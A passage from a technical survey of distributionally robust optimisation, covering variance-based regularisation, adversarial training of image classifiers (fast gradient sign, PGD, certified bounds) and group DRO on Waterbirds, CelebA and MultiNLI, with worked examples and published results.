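Suppose a single measurement has means of 0 and 10 in the two classes, and standard deviations of 1 and 4. Then *d*\* = 10/5 = 2, the boundary is at 2, and each class has a worst-case error rate of 1/5, or 20 per cent. If both classes were normally distributed, the error rate would be about 2.3 per cent. The boundary would be the same, as Lanckriet and colleagues point out, so dropping the assumption of normality changes only the accuracy that one can guarantee.

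In their tests, averaged over 50 random splits of each data set, the linear version classified 97.2 per cent of breast cancer cases correctly, against 92.6 per cent for a linear support vector machine. On radar signals from the ionosphere it did slightly worse than the support vector machine, with 85.4 against 87.8 per cent. The guarantees were often weak. For a diabetes data set the guaranteed accuracy was 31.2 per cent, lower than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, while the actual accuracy was 73.8 per cent.

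Even these guarantees assume that the estimated means and covariances are correct. Lanckriet and colleagues handle errors in these estimates with a simple change to the inputs. If the squared errors in the entries of the estimated covariance matrix Σ add up to at most ρ², the largest possible variance is *w*ᵀΣ*w* + ρ‖*w*‖², where the second term is the ridge penalty.

### Penalising variation in the loss

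Reweighting the training examples, instead of moving them, leads to a penalty on how much the loss varies between examples. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, measured the distance from equal weights by the *chi-square divergence*. Their ambiguity set contains all non-negative weights *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ that add up to 1 and satisfy

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i(np_i-1)^2\le r.$$

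Let the losses ℓᵢ have mean $\bar\ell$ and standard deviation *s*. Reweighting raises the expected loss by ∑(*p*ᵢ − 1/*n*)(ℓᵢ − $\bar\ell$). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most √(2*r*) × *s*, with equality when

$$p_i=\frac1n\Big(1+\sqrt{2r}\,\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}\Big).$$

So the worst case is exactly $\bar\ell$ + √(2*r*) *s* if none of these weights is negative. That requires the smallest loss to be at most *s*/√(2*r*) below the mean. Otherwise the worst case is lower than this value, by at most 2*r* times the range of the losses.

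For the shop's five losses (0, 0, 0, 10 and 20), the formula's value of 9.6 at *r* = 0.1 is exact for this divergence. At *r* = 2 it gives 6 + 2 × 8 = 22, which is impossible because no day had a loss above 20. The worst-case weighting at *r* = 2 puts all the weight on the last day, so the true worst case is 20. Minimising the formula could even lead to absurd choices, since a shop that lost 20 every day would score 20 and appear better than this one. The true worst case avoids this mistake because its weights are non-negative, so raising a loss can never lower the worst case.

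The last section gave the same expression as an approximation for relative entropy, where Henry Lam had derived the leading term. Kuhn and colleagues explain that most smooth divergences resemble chi-square near equal weights, so the approximation is often good for small sets. The worst-case version also has a computational advantage when the loss is convex, because the worst case over weights stays convex, while adding the standard deviation directly usually makes the training problem non-convex.

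### Better averages from a worst-case objective

ERM is prone to the optimiser's curse, because the model it selects may have a low training loss partly by luck. If *r* = ρ/*n* for a fixed ρ, the worst case adds a penalty proportional to the sampling error of the average loss, as a confidence limit does. With little data, a worst-case objective can therefore find a model with a lower average loss on new cases. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that protection raises the average risk, because that proof assumed a known prior. Here, protection raises the average loss on the training data.

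Duchi and Namkoong constructed a median-estimation problem in which the robust method's excess loss is at most 45 ln(*n*)/*n* with high probability, while empirical risk minimisation has at least an 8.8 per cent chance of an excess loss of 1/√*n* or more. The robust method's bound falls below 1/√*n* only when *n* reaches about 330,000, so the theorem does not establish an advantage for smaller samples.

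Duchi and Namkoong compared their robust method with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in a simulation where the task was to estimate 50 numbers from noisy data. With 100 observations and the strongest noise, the average excess loss over 1,200 runs was 4.15 for ERM and 0.71 for the robust method. They acknowledge that the setting favours their method. At the true values the noise has no effect on the loss, so those values minimise both the expected loss and its variance.

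The results were less clear on real data, where the task was to predict whether an HIV enzyme cuts a given protein fragment. The dataset had 6,590 examples with 50,960 features each, and the enzyme cuts about a fifth of the fragments. Each of 50 runs used nine-tenths of the data for training. All the models had the same limit on the sum of their absolute weights, so even the ERM model was regularised. They were trained with the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

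| ρ | Average logistic loss on new cases | Errors, all | Errors, rare class | Errors, common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.171 | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% |
| 100 | 0.176 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.194 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% |
| 10,000 | 0.303 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% |

The robust models made fewer errors, mainly because they did better on the rare class. But their average logistic loss on new cases rose at every setting, so the experiment does not show the improvement that the theory describes. Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain why errors fell while loss rose. The gain in accuracy is also small, at about five fewer errors per test set of 659. With ρ = 10,000, *r* is about 1.7, so the set is not small.

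Too much protection can also reduce accuracy. In a test on 804,414 news documents, moderate values of ρ improved precision (the share of assigned labels that were correct) and recall (the share of true labels that the models found). At ρ = 1,000,000, precision fell to 91.2 per cent, below ERM's 92.7. For economics, the rarest category, precision fell from 89.0 to 74.8 per cent.

With plenty of data, chance affects the training loss less, so there is less for the penalty to correct. Duchi and Namkoong show that in smooth problems the penalty then increases the expected loss by an amount proportional to ρ/*n*. The increase is larger when the standard deviation of the loss changes more steeply near the best parameters. In linear regression with normally distributed errors, the increase vanishes in large samples, but ordinary least squares is already essentially optimal there, so the worst-case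 objective offers no improvement.

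## How did worst-case optimisation reach neural networks?

*Adversarial training* means training a network on inputs altered, within declared limits, to raise its loss. It has the same objective as robust optimisation, with a separate uncertainty set around each training example. Some of the researchers who developed it between 2006 and 2017 cited the robust-optimisation literature, while others arrived at the same formula after noticing that tiny changes to a picture can fool a network. Adversarial training lacks robust optimisation's worst-case guarantee because no known method solves the inner maximisation exactly for a large network in reasonable time.

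### Deleting a classifier's best clues

A spam filter may rely heavily on a few words, and spammers can stop using them. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) treated this as a game between one player who chooses the weights of a linear classifier and another who deletes *K* features from each example by setting them to zero. Feature *j* of example *i* contributes *y*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ to the margin, so the worst deletion removes the *K* largest contributions. Suppose three words contribute 4, 0.5 and 0.5 under one set of weights, and 1.5 each under another. The first set has the larger margin, 5 compared with 4.5, but the worst single deletion reduces it to 1, compared with 3 for the second.

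Duality handles the sum of the *K* largest contributions as it does Bertsimas and Sim's budget of errors, so training becomes a single quadratic program that can be solved exactly. Globerson and Roweis do not cite Bertsimas and Sim, who had published their version two years earlier. They do cite earlier robust optimisation work by El Ghaoui and colleagues, a 2003 report on classifying examples whose exact position is uncertain.

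They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, training on 50 images per digit and deleting random pixels from the test images. As they deleted more pixels, the robust classifier's error rate rose more slowly than a support vector machine's. For telling 4s from 7s with 50 pixels missing, the robust classifier did best when trained to withstand 25 worst-case deletions, presumably because random deletions do less damage.

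The exact solution works only when the classifier is linear and the deleted features are chosen separately for each example. If the same features must be deleted from every example, the training problem is still convex, but the only evident way to find the worst set of features is to try every combination.

### Small changes that fool a network

A neural network passes its input through many layers of simple functions with adjustable weights, so its output is not linear in the input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that accurate image classifiers misclassify some pictures after changes that people can barely see. Researchers call these altered inputs *adversarial examples*. To find one for a picture *x* and a chosen wrong label *l*, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change *r* that makes the classifier *f* output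 *l*:

$$\min_r\|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\;x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

In practice they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty. This gives the exact answer when the loss is convex in the input, but only an approximation for a neural network.

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy reversed the search in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They fixed the size of the change and looked for the most harmful change of that size. If each input value may move by up to ε, and the loss is roughly linear near *x*, the worst choice moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

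$$x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell).$$

This *fast gradient sign method* finds the worst corner of a box, as in robust linear programming, and needs only one gradient. It also suggests why small changes to the inputs can have a large effect. A small colour picture might have 3,072 inputs. If a linear score gives each input a weight of size 0.01, moving every input by 0.03 in the harmful direction changes the score by 0.92. Moving each input by the same amount in a random direction typically changes the score by about 0.017, because the moves mostly cancel out.

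Goodfellow and his co-authors then trained networks on a weighted sum of the loss on ordinary examples and the loss on altered ones. On handwritten digits, this lowered the error rate from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent on altered images and from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent on ordinary ones. They remarked that one can see the procedure as minimising the worst-case error. Hodges and Lehmann's restricted Bayes rules come from a similar weighted sum, but the second term in Goodfellow's sum averages a separate worst case for each example.

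### One objective, two routes

In November 2015 two groups made the worst case the whole objective. Write θ for the network's weights, *x*ᵢ for an input, *y*ᵢ for its label and δᵢ for the change to the input. Both groups proposed to solve

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) took the idea for *Learning with a Strong Adversary* from Goodfellow's remark and cited no work on robust optimisation. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) derived the same objective from robust optimisation. They cited the book by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, as well as Xu, Caramanis and Mannor's results on the lasso and support vector machines. Neither paper cites the other. Shaham's paper therefore has a documented link to the older theory, while Huang's version appears to be a parallel invention.

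Both groups approximated the inner maximum with a single step, and their results looked encouraging. Huang and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Without batch normalisation, a common aid to training, it was 86.4 per cent accurate on unaltered photographs and 75.0 per cent accurate under their strongest attack. An ordinary network trained with dropout, a common form of regularisation, scored 88.1 and 46.6 per cent. Shaham and colleagues found that accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs rose slightly, from 90.8 to 91.4 per cent.

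A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. Shaham and colleagues tested their networks on adversarial examples designed to fool the original network, and on new ones constructed in a single step. Critics later pointed out that the paper's reported accuracy of 70 per cent was impossible when every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by 0.7. Changes of just over 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart. The one-step attack had therefore missed the worst case, in which accuracy would be far lower.

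### The citation of Wald

Those critics were Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who used a stronger attack. They stated the objective for the distribution 𝒟 that produces the examples:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

They wrote that such formulations have a long history in robust optimisation, "going back to Wald". They cited three of Wald's works, the book by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, and both papers from November 2015, but not Globerson and Roweis.

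The reference to Wald credits an earlier form of the idea but does not show that his work led to the method. The training procedure uses none of his theorems, and the founders of robust optimisation had drawn little on his work. The objectives also differ slightly. Wald took the largest of several expected losses, whereas this method takes the expected value of each example's largest loss. The two agree if Nature chooses a distribution by moving each example separately within 𝒮, because the worst distribution then results from making the worst move for every example. The distributions Nature can choose in this way form the Wasserstein set in which no observation may move by more than a fixed amount.

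### Training step by step

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. Mądry and colleagues allowed every value to change by up to 8, which is usually hard to see. Training then alternates between searching for a harmful change and updating the weights.

The search is *projected gradient ascent*, usually called PGD because one can also describe it as gradient descent on the negative loss. It starts from a random change δ inside the box. At each step it computes how the loss responds to each colour value, moves every value by 2 in the harmful direction, and cuts back any total change larger than 8:

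$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{clip}_{[-8,\,8]}\big(\delta+2\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y))\big).$$

After seven such steps, the optimiser updates the weights as in ordinary training, but using the altered photograph instead of the original. Each update takes eight forward and backward passes through the network rather than one, so training takes about eight times as long.

A single large step can miss the worst case when the loss is nonlinear. Suppose an attack can increase one input value by any δ between 0 and 1, which raises the loss by 4δ(1 − δ). The slope at zero is positive, so the one-step attack moves to δ = 1, where the loss is back at its original value. Two steps of 0.25 reach the maximum at δ = 0.5.

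The second operation needs the gradient of the worst-case loss φ(θ) = max ℓ(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), but the worst δ itself changes with θ. *Danskin's theorem* gives conditions under which one can ignore this. The set 𝒮 must be closed and bounded, the loss must have a continuous gradient in θ, and a single δ\* must attain the maximum. Then

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

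The optimiser can therefore treat the worst input as fixed and train on it as usual. The worst δ may shift slightly when θ changes, but δ\* already maximised the loss, so the shift adds almost nothing to it. Huang and colleagues had proved a similar result, valid for almost every θ, without naming Danskin.

If several changes tie for the worst, the formula fails. The slope of φ in a direction *h* is then the largest of the slopes $h^\top\nabla_\theta\ell$ at the tied changes. Moving against the gradient at one of them does not always lower the worst-case loss, although Mądry and colleagues concluded that it does. For example, with a single weight θ, a change δ between −1 and 1, and the loss (θ − δ)², the worst-case loss is (|θ| + 1)², which is lowest at θ = 0. There δ = −1 and δ = 1 tie, with gradients of 2 and −2, and moving against either gradient raises the worst-case loss. Such ties are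 common at minimax solutions.

Networks break two more of the conditions. Many contain units that output max(0, *z*), whose slope jumps at zero. More seriously, the search may find only a local maximum. The update then improves the network's response to that altered photograph, but a more harmful one may remain. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both problems and rely on experiments, in which the loss on altered training images fell steadily.

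### What Mądry and colleagues found

Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network, a standard design for image recognition, with a version ten times as wide. They trained each network on unaltered photographs, on one-step alterations and on seven-step PGD alterations. The table shows accuracy on all 10,000 test photographs, with every attack limited to changes of 8.

| Network and training | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
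|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, one-step | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, one-step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the strongest attack in the table from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent, but lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. The narrow network lost 13.3 points of clean accuracy for a similar gain. Researchers still disagree about why clean accuracy falls. Network size clearly mattered here, and separating whole boxes around the examples may require a more complicated boundary than separating only the examples. On handwritten digits, the smallest networks gave every image the same label after PGD training.

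Networks given one-step training failed completely against PGD. They were more accurate on one-step alterations than on clean photographs, which suggests they had learned to recognise the attack's narrow range of alterations. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) identified a similar failure, which they called "catastrophic overfitting". They found that one-step training with a random starting point was as effective as PGD training and took roughly as much computation as ordinary training.

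### What is lost without convexity

If the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the changes to the input, suitable algorithms provably find the minimax solution. In *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) prove that their algorithm converges under strict versions of these assumptions, but acknowledge that deep networks violate them. In *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, Salehi and Hassibi (2020) study linear classifiers, for which the inner maximum has a formula. They prove that gradient descent on separable data approaches the direction of a robust maximum-margin classifier.

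For a deep network, any attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so measured robust accuracy may be too high. In the table, increasing the attack from 7 to 20 steps lowers the wide PGD-trained network's accuracy from 50.0 to 45.8 per cent. For a network trained on handwritten digits, accuracy was 93.2 per cent under one run of 40 steps and 89.3 per cent under the best of 20 runs of 100 steps each.

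Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the gap between the losses PGD found and the true worst case was small. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, it found many separate local maxima, but their losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. This evidence is weaker than the guarantees in robust linear programming, where duality proves that no worse case exists.

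Some of the older theory applies again if Nature must choose from a short list of alterations. *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (2019) replaces the inner search with a random choice from such a list, with Nature setting the probabilities. The expected loss is linear in those probabilities, so the inner problem is concave. The resulting networks did about as well against common attacks as networks trained with the best existing methods, but the method only approximates the original problem because the list may omit harmful alterations.

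A further loss concerns the order of play. Suppose a classifier sees equal numbers of cats, dogs and foxes. An attacker can alter any picture into an image halfway between its animal and either of the other two. There are three of these ambiguous images, and each pair of animals shares one.

An animal is safe from a deterministic classifier only if both of its ambiguous images get its label. Any two animals share an image, so at most one animal can be safe, and the attacker can make the classifier wrong at least two-thirds of the time. A classifier that labels each ambiguous image by tossing a fair coin, after the attacker has chosen the image, is wrong only half the time. The attacker can also guarantee an error rate of at least one half by choosing between each animal's two images at random. The deterministic game therefore has no equilibrium, but the randomised game has one with an error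 rate of one half.

Rafael Pinot and colleagues proved in 2020 that a general version of this game has no equilibrium when both sides are deterministic. In 2021 Laurent Meunier and colleagues showed that when both sides randomise, the value of the game is the same whichever side moves first. Standard adversarial training produces a single deterministic network, so it cannot benefit from randomising.

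### Bounds that hold for every allowed change

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used duality to bound the worst case from above. In many networks, each hidden unit receives a number *z* and outputs *a* = max(0, *z*). If the allowed changes keep *z* between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, one can replace this bent line with the triangle around it:

$$a\ge0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The enlarged problem includes every output the real network can produce, and finding its worst case is a linear program. Any feasible solution of the dual therefore gives an upper bound on the real network's worst case. Wong and Kolter computed such a bound with a calculation much like a backward pass through the network, so they could train the network to make the bound small. If the correct label still scores highest under the bound, no allowed change to that input can make the network misclassify it.

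The method is a safe approximation, like those for NP-hard constraints in robust optimisation, and it can fail to certify a network that is safe. For example, a tiny network that outputs max(0, *x*) − max(0, 2*x*) for an input *x* between −1 and 1 has a largest output of 0. In the enlarged problem, the first unit may output up to (*x* + 1)/2, so the total can reach 0.5 at *x* = 0. If an output above 0.3 would cause an error, the method would not certify this network. On handwritten digits, Wong and Kolter trained a network with an error rate provably below 5.8 per cent for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

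Aman Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi stayed closer to DRO. They used the dual of the Wasserstein problem with *p* = 2, but fixed the charge λ for distance in advance instead of optimising it, which still gives an upper limit on the worst-case expected loss. For each example, the inner search looks for the input *z* that maximises

$$\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda\|z-x_i\|^2.$$

If the loss is smooth in the input, a large enough λ makes this expression concave, and gradient ascent can find its global maximum. For example, suppose the loss is δ² + δ for a change δ between −1 and 1. Gradient ascent on the loss alone from δ = −0.8 goes to −1, where the loss is 0, and misses the maximum of 2 at δ = 1. With λ = 2, subtracting the penalty 2δ² gives δ − δ², which has a single peak at δ = 0.5.

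However, a high λ corresponds to a small ambiguity set. Covering larger changes may require a λ so low that the expression is no longer concave, which makes the inner maximum only approximate again. The proof also excludes networks with max(0, *z*) units, because the slope of these units jumps at zero.

Certified and measured robustness have both improved since 2017, but certified accuracy is much lower. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 in each colour value, Bohang Zhang and colleagues certified about 40 per cent accuracy in 2022. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues measured about 74 per cent in 2024, on a different network and using stronger attacks than those in the table.

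### Changes outside the declared set

Even a perfect solution of the inner problem would protect a network only against the changes in its uncertainty set. Shaham and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with three different uncertainty sets, then tested them on adversarial examples made with all three. The network trained against changes to one or a few pixels classified 34 per cent of these examples correctly, compared with 80 per cent for the network trained against small changes to every pixel.

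Worst-case training can fit a network closely to the declared set of changes. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded that size. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of the three set pixels below some threshold to zero. Digit images consist mostly of nearly black and nearly white pixels, so a threshold removes small changes completely but stops working when the changes are large enough to cross it.

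Mądry and colleagues also reported good accuracy against a different kind of attack, which limits the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. In 2018 Lukas Schott and colleagues used other attacks and found that the same network was highly vulnerable to such changes. It was easier to fool than an ordinary network when the attacker altered only a few pixels. The original tests probably missed this weakness because of the network's thresholds. The slope is zero wherever a pixel stays below the threshold, so a gradient-based search has no direction to follow there.

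## What happens when the worst case is taken over groups of data?

Group DRO trains a model to minimise the highest average loss among predefined groups of data. It usually lowers average accuracy slightly while improving accuracy on small groups that ordinary training neglects. The gains were much smaller with large neural networks until researchers stopped the networks from fitting every training example. Later tests found that simpler methods often did about as well.

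### Raising the weight of the worst group

Suppose each training example belongs to one of *m* labelled groups, and write *L*_g(θ) for the average loss of group *g*. Group DRO solves

$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\max_q\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta),$$

where the weights *q*_g are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, so Nature may change how common each group is but not what its examples look like. The group labels are needed only for training.

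Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It first raises the weights of groups with high losses and rescales them to add up to 1:

$$q_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{q_g\,e^{\nu L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\nu L_h(\theta)}}.$$

It then takes a gradient step in θ on the reweighted loss. The number ν sets how fast the weights react.

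For example, suppose the model is a single number θ. Groups A, B and C make up 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the data, their correct answers are 0, 1 and 2, and the loss is half the squared error. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) gives the average answer, θ = 0.25. Suppose training starts at this value with equal group weights and ν = 1, and each round moves θ a quarter of the way towards the weighted average answer. The first round multiplies the weights of A, B and C by 1.03, 1.32 and 4.62 before rescaling.

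| | Weights of A, B, C | θ | Losses of A, B, C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (ERM) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.25 | 0.03, 0.28, 1.53 | 0.14 |
| After round 1 | 15%, 19%, 66% | 0.57 | 0.16, 0.09, 1.03 | 0.19 |
| After round 2 | 8%, 9%, 83% | 0.86 | 0.37, 0.01, 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Solution | 50%, 0%, 50% | 1.00 | 0.50, 0.00, 0.50 | 0.43 |

The solution cuts the largest group loss by two-thirds but almost triples the average loss, because 80 per cent of the data belong to group A.

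A third round would overshoot the solution and take θ to 1.10, since C's weight still reflects its earlier losses. The convergence guarantee therefore applies to the average of θ over all rounds. If the loss is convex, the worst-group loss of that average approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings.

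Ordinary training with fixed weights of ½ on A and ½ on C would also give θ = 1. These weights are a least favourable prior over the groups. Such a prior always exists when the loss is convex and some mild conditions hold, but it may not exist for neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a non-convex example in which the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a model whose worst-case loss is 1.

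### When nobody has labelled the groups

Many online services do not know which group a user belongs to. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services that keep retraining on data from the users who stay. If a model serves a minority group badly, members of that group leave, and the next model is trained on even less data about them.

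A small imbalance can start this process. Suppose 501 users want an answer of −1, 499 want +1, and each user's loss is the distance from the answer they want. ERM gives −1, so the larger group has no loss and each user in the smaller group has a loss of 2. An answer of 0 would give everyone a loss of 1 and raise the total only from 998 to 1,000.

Without labels one can't calculate the group losses, so Hashimoto and colleagues guard against every reweighting of the data in a chi-square ball. They leave out the factor of ½ that Duchi and Namkoong put in the divergence, and set the radius to

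$$r=\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big)^2.$$

Here α is the share of the data in the smallest group to be protected. They prove that the worst-case loss over the ball is at least as high as the loss of any group of that size or larger, so minimising it limits the loss of every such group. The radius is larger than necessary. For a group with a tenth of the data it is 81, but a radius of 1/α − 1 = 9 is enough to allow all the weight to go to that group.

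The dual is

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+C\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[((\ell-\eta)^+)^2\big]}\Big\},$$

where *C* grows with the radius. Examples with a loss below η have no influence, and larger losses count by the square of the excess. In practice one can tune η directly.

In a simulated classification task with two groups, ERM started out fair, but in most runs one group's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds of retraining. DRO kept that group's accuracy at about 80 per cent.

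A second experiment tested autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand crowd workers each copied ten tweets using one of the systems and said whether they would keep using it. For the African-American English tweets, which were the minority, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70 to 85 per cent. Both fell slightly for the majority. But the workers were copying other people's tweets, and the researchers simulated the long-run changes in user numbers from the survey answers.

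Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, showed that divergence balls have a weakness in classification. If every error has a loss of 1 and every correct answer a loss of 0, the worst-case distribution shifts weight from correct answers to errors. The worst-case error rate then depends only on the overall share of errors, not on how they are spread across groups. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 5 per cent of the data, but one spreads its errors evenly across groups while the other misclassifies an entire small group. With *r* = 0.5, both have a worst-case error rate of about 20 per cent. Minimising the worst-case error rate therefore selects the same classifier as minimising the ordinary error rate.

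If the ball is very large, good and bad classifiers can have the same worst-case error rate. With *r* = 81, it is 100 per cent for any classifier that gets more than about 1.2 per cent of the data wrong.

Training normally uses a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss, but this only partly avoids the problem. Hu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the worst-case solution can make the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With a less flexible model, the worst-case solution corresponds to ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. The steeper loss may help a minority, as it did in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, but it also makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

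Their remedy is to let Nature reweight only whole groups that the user specifies. They tested it with linear classifiers, using the classes as groups. On Adult, a standard data set, the worst-case error rate fell from 30.4 to 19.1 per cent, while the ordinary error rate rose from 15.3 to 18.7 per cent. Reweighting individual examples had left both almost unchanged. The trade-off varied between data sets. For detecting phishing websites, grouping lowered the worst-case error rate without raising the ordinary error rate. For satellite images, it raised the ordinary error rate from 25.2 to 32.2 per cent without improving the worst case.

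### Networks that fit every training example

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer:

- *Waterbirds* consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land.
- In *CelebA*, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
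- *MultiNLI* asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions. The smallest group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, in which the second sentence contains such a word but does follow from the first.

The table shows percentage accuracy on new examples. The strong penalty is a ridge penalty 10,000 times the usual size for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. Early stopping means ending training before the network fits all the data.

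| Data and training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
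| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard training, group DRO brought almost no improvement on CelebA and MultiNLI. Every network was at least 99 per cent accurate on its worst training group, so the group weights had hardly any training loss to act on. A network can reach this point by classifying most birds by their background and memorising the 56 exceptions, which doesn't help it classify new waterbirds on land.

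Strong regularisation prevents the network from memorising every training example, so the objective determines which ones it fits. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM's accuracy on its worst training group was 35.7 per cent, compared with 97.5 per cent for group DRO.

Regularisation lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy in most cases, so comparing the methods at the same regularisation setting can exaggerate the benefit of group DRO. It is fairer to compare each method at its best settings. Switching from ERM to group DRO then raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7 to 91.4 per cent on Waterbirds, from 47.8 to 88.9 on CelebA and from 66.4 to 77.7 on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 percentage points respectively.

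Some of these results include a correction for group size. A model memorises small groups more easily, so for these groups the training loss understates the loss on new examples by more. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add *C*/√*n*_g to the loss of a group with *n*_g examples. With *C* = 2, their best value for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 and about 0.03 for a group of 3,500. Used with the strong penalty, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7.

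### Why the weights stop mattering

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models the weights do not affect the final result. Take a linear model with three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples with features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), each with a target of 1. Every gradient step adds a multiple of each example's features to the parameters, which therefore always have the form (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*). Only *a* = *b* = ⅓ fits both targets. If the second example has a hundred times the weight of the first, training takes a different path to the same solution.

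The same argument applies to any linear model with more parameters than examples, if the examples are linearly independent and the training error goes to zero. With the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the largest-margin classifier, again regardless of how the examples are weighted. For neural networks trained on squared error, the difference between reweighted training and ERM shrinks to zero as the width grows.

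A ridge penalty makes the result depend on the weights, but a small one has little effect. If the training loss still falls below ε, the network's outputs differ from those of ERM by at most order √ε. To make a larger difference, the penalty has to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data, as it did in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

The theory assumes that training continues indefinitely and that every weight settles at a positive value. It also treats extremely wide networks as nearly linear. Real networks can depart from the theory, which may be why group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent without extra regularisation.

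### Balanced data and well-tuned baselines

A simpler way to help small groups is to balance the data, either by sampling every group equally often or by discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, discarding leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared both methods with group DRO and ERM in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data, in per cent. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not.

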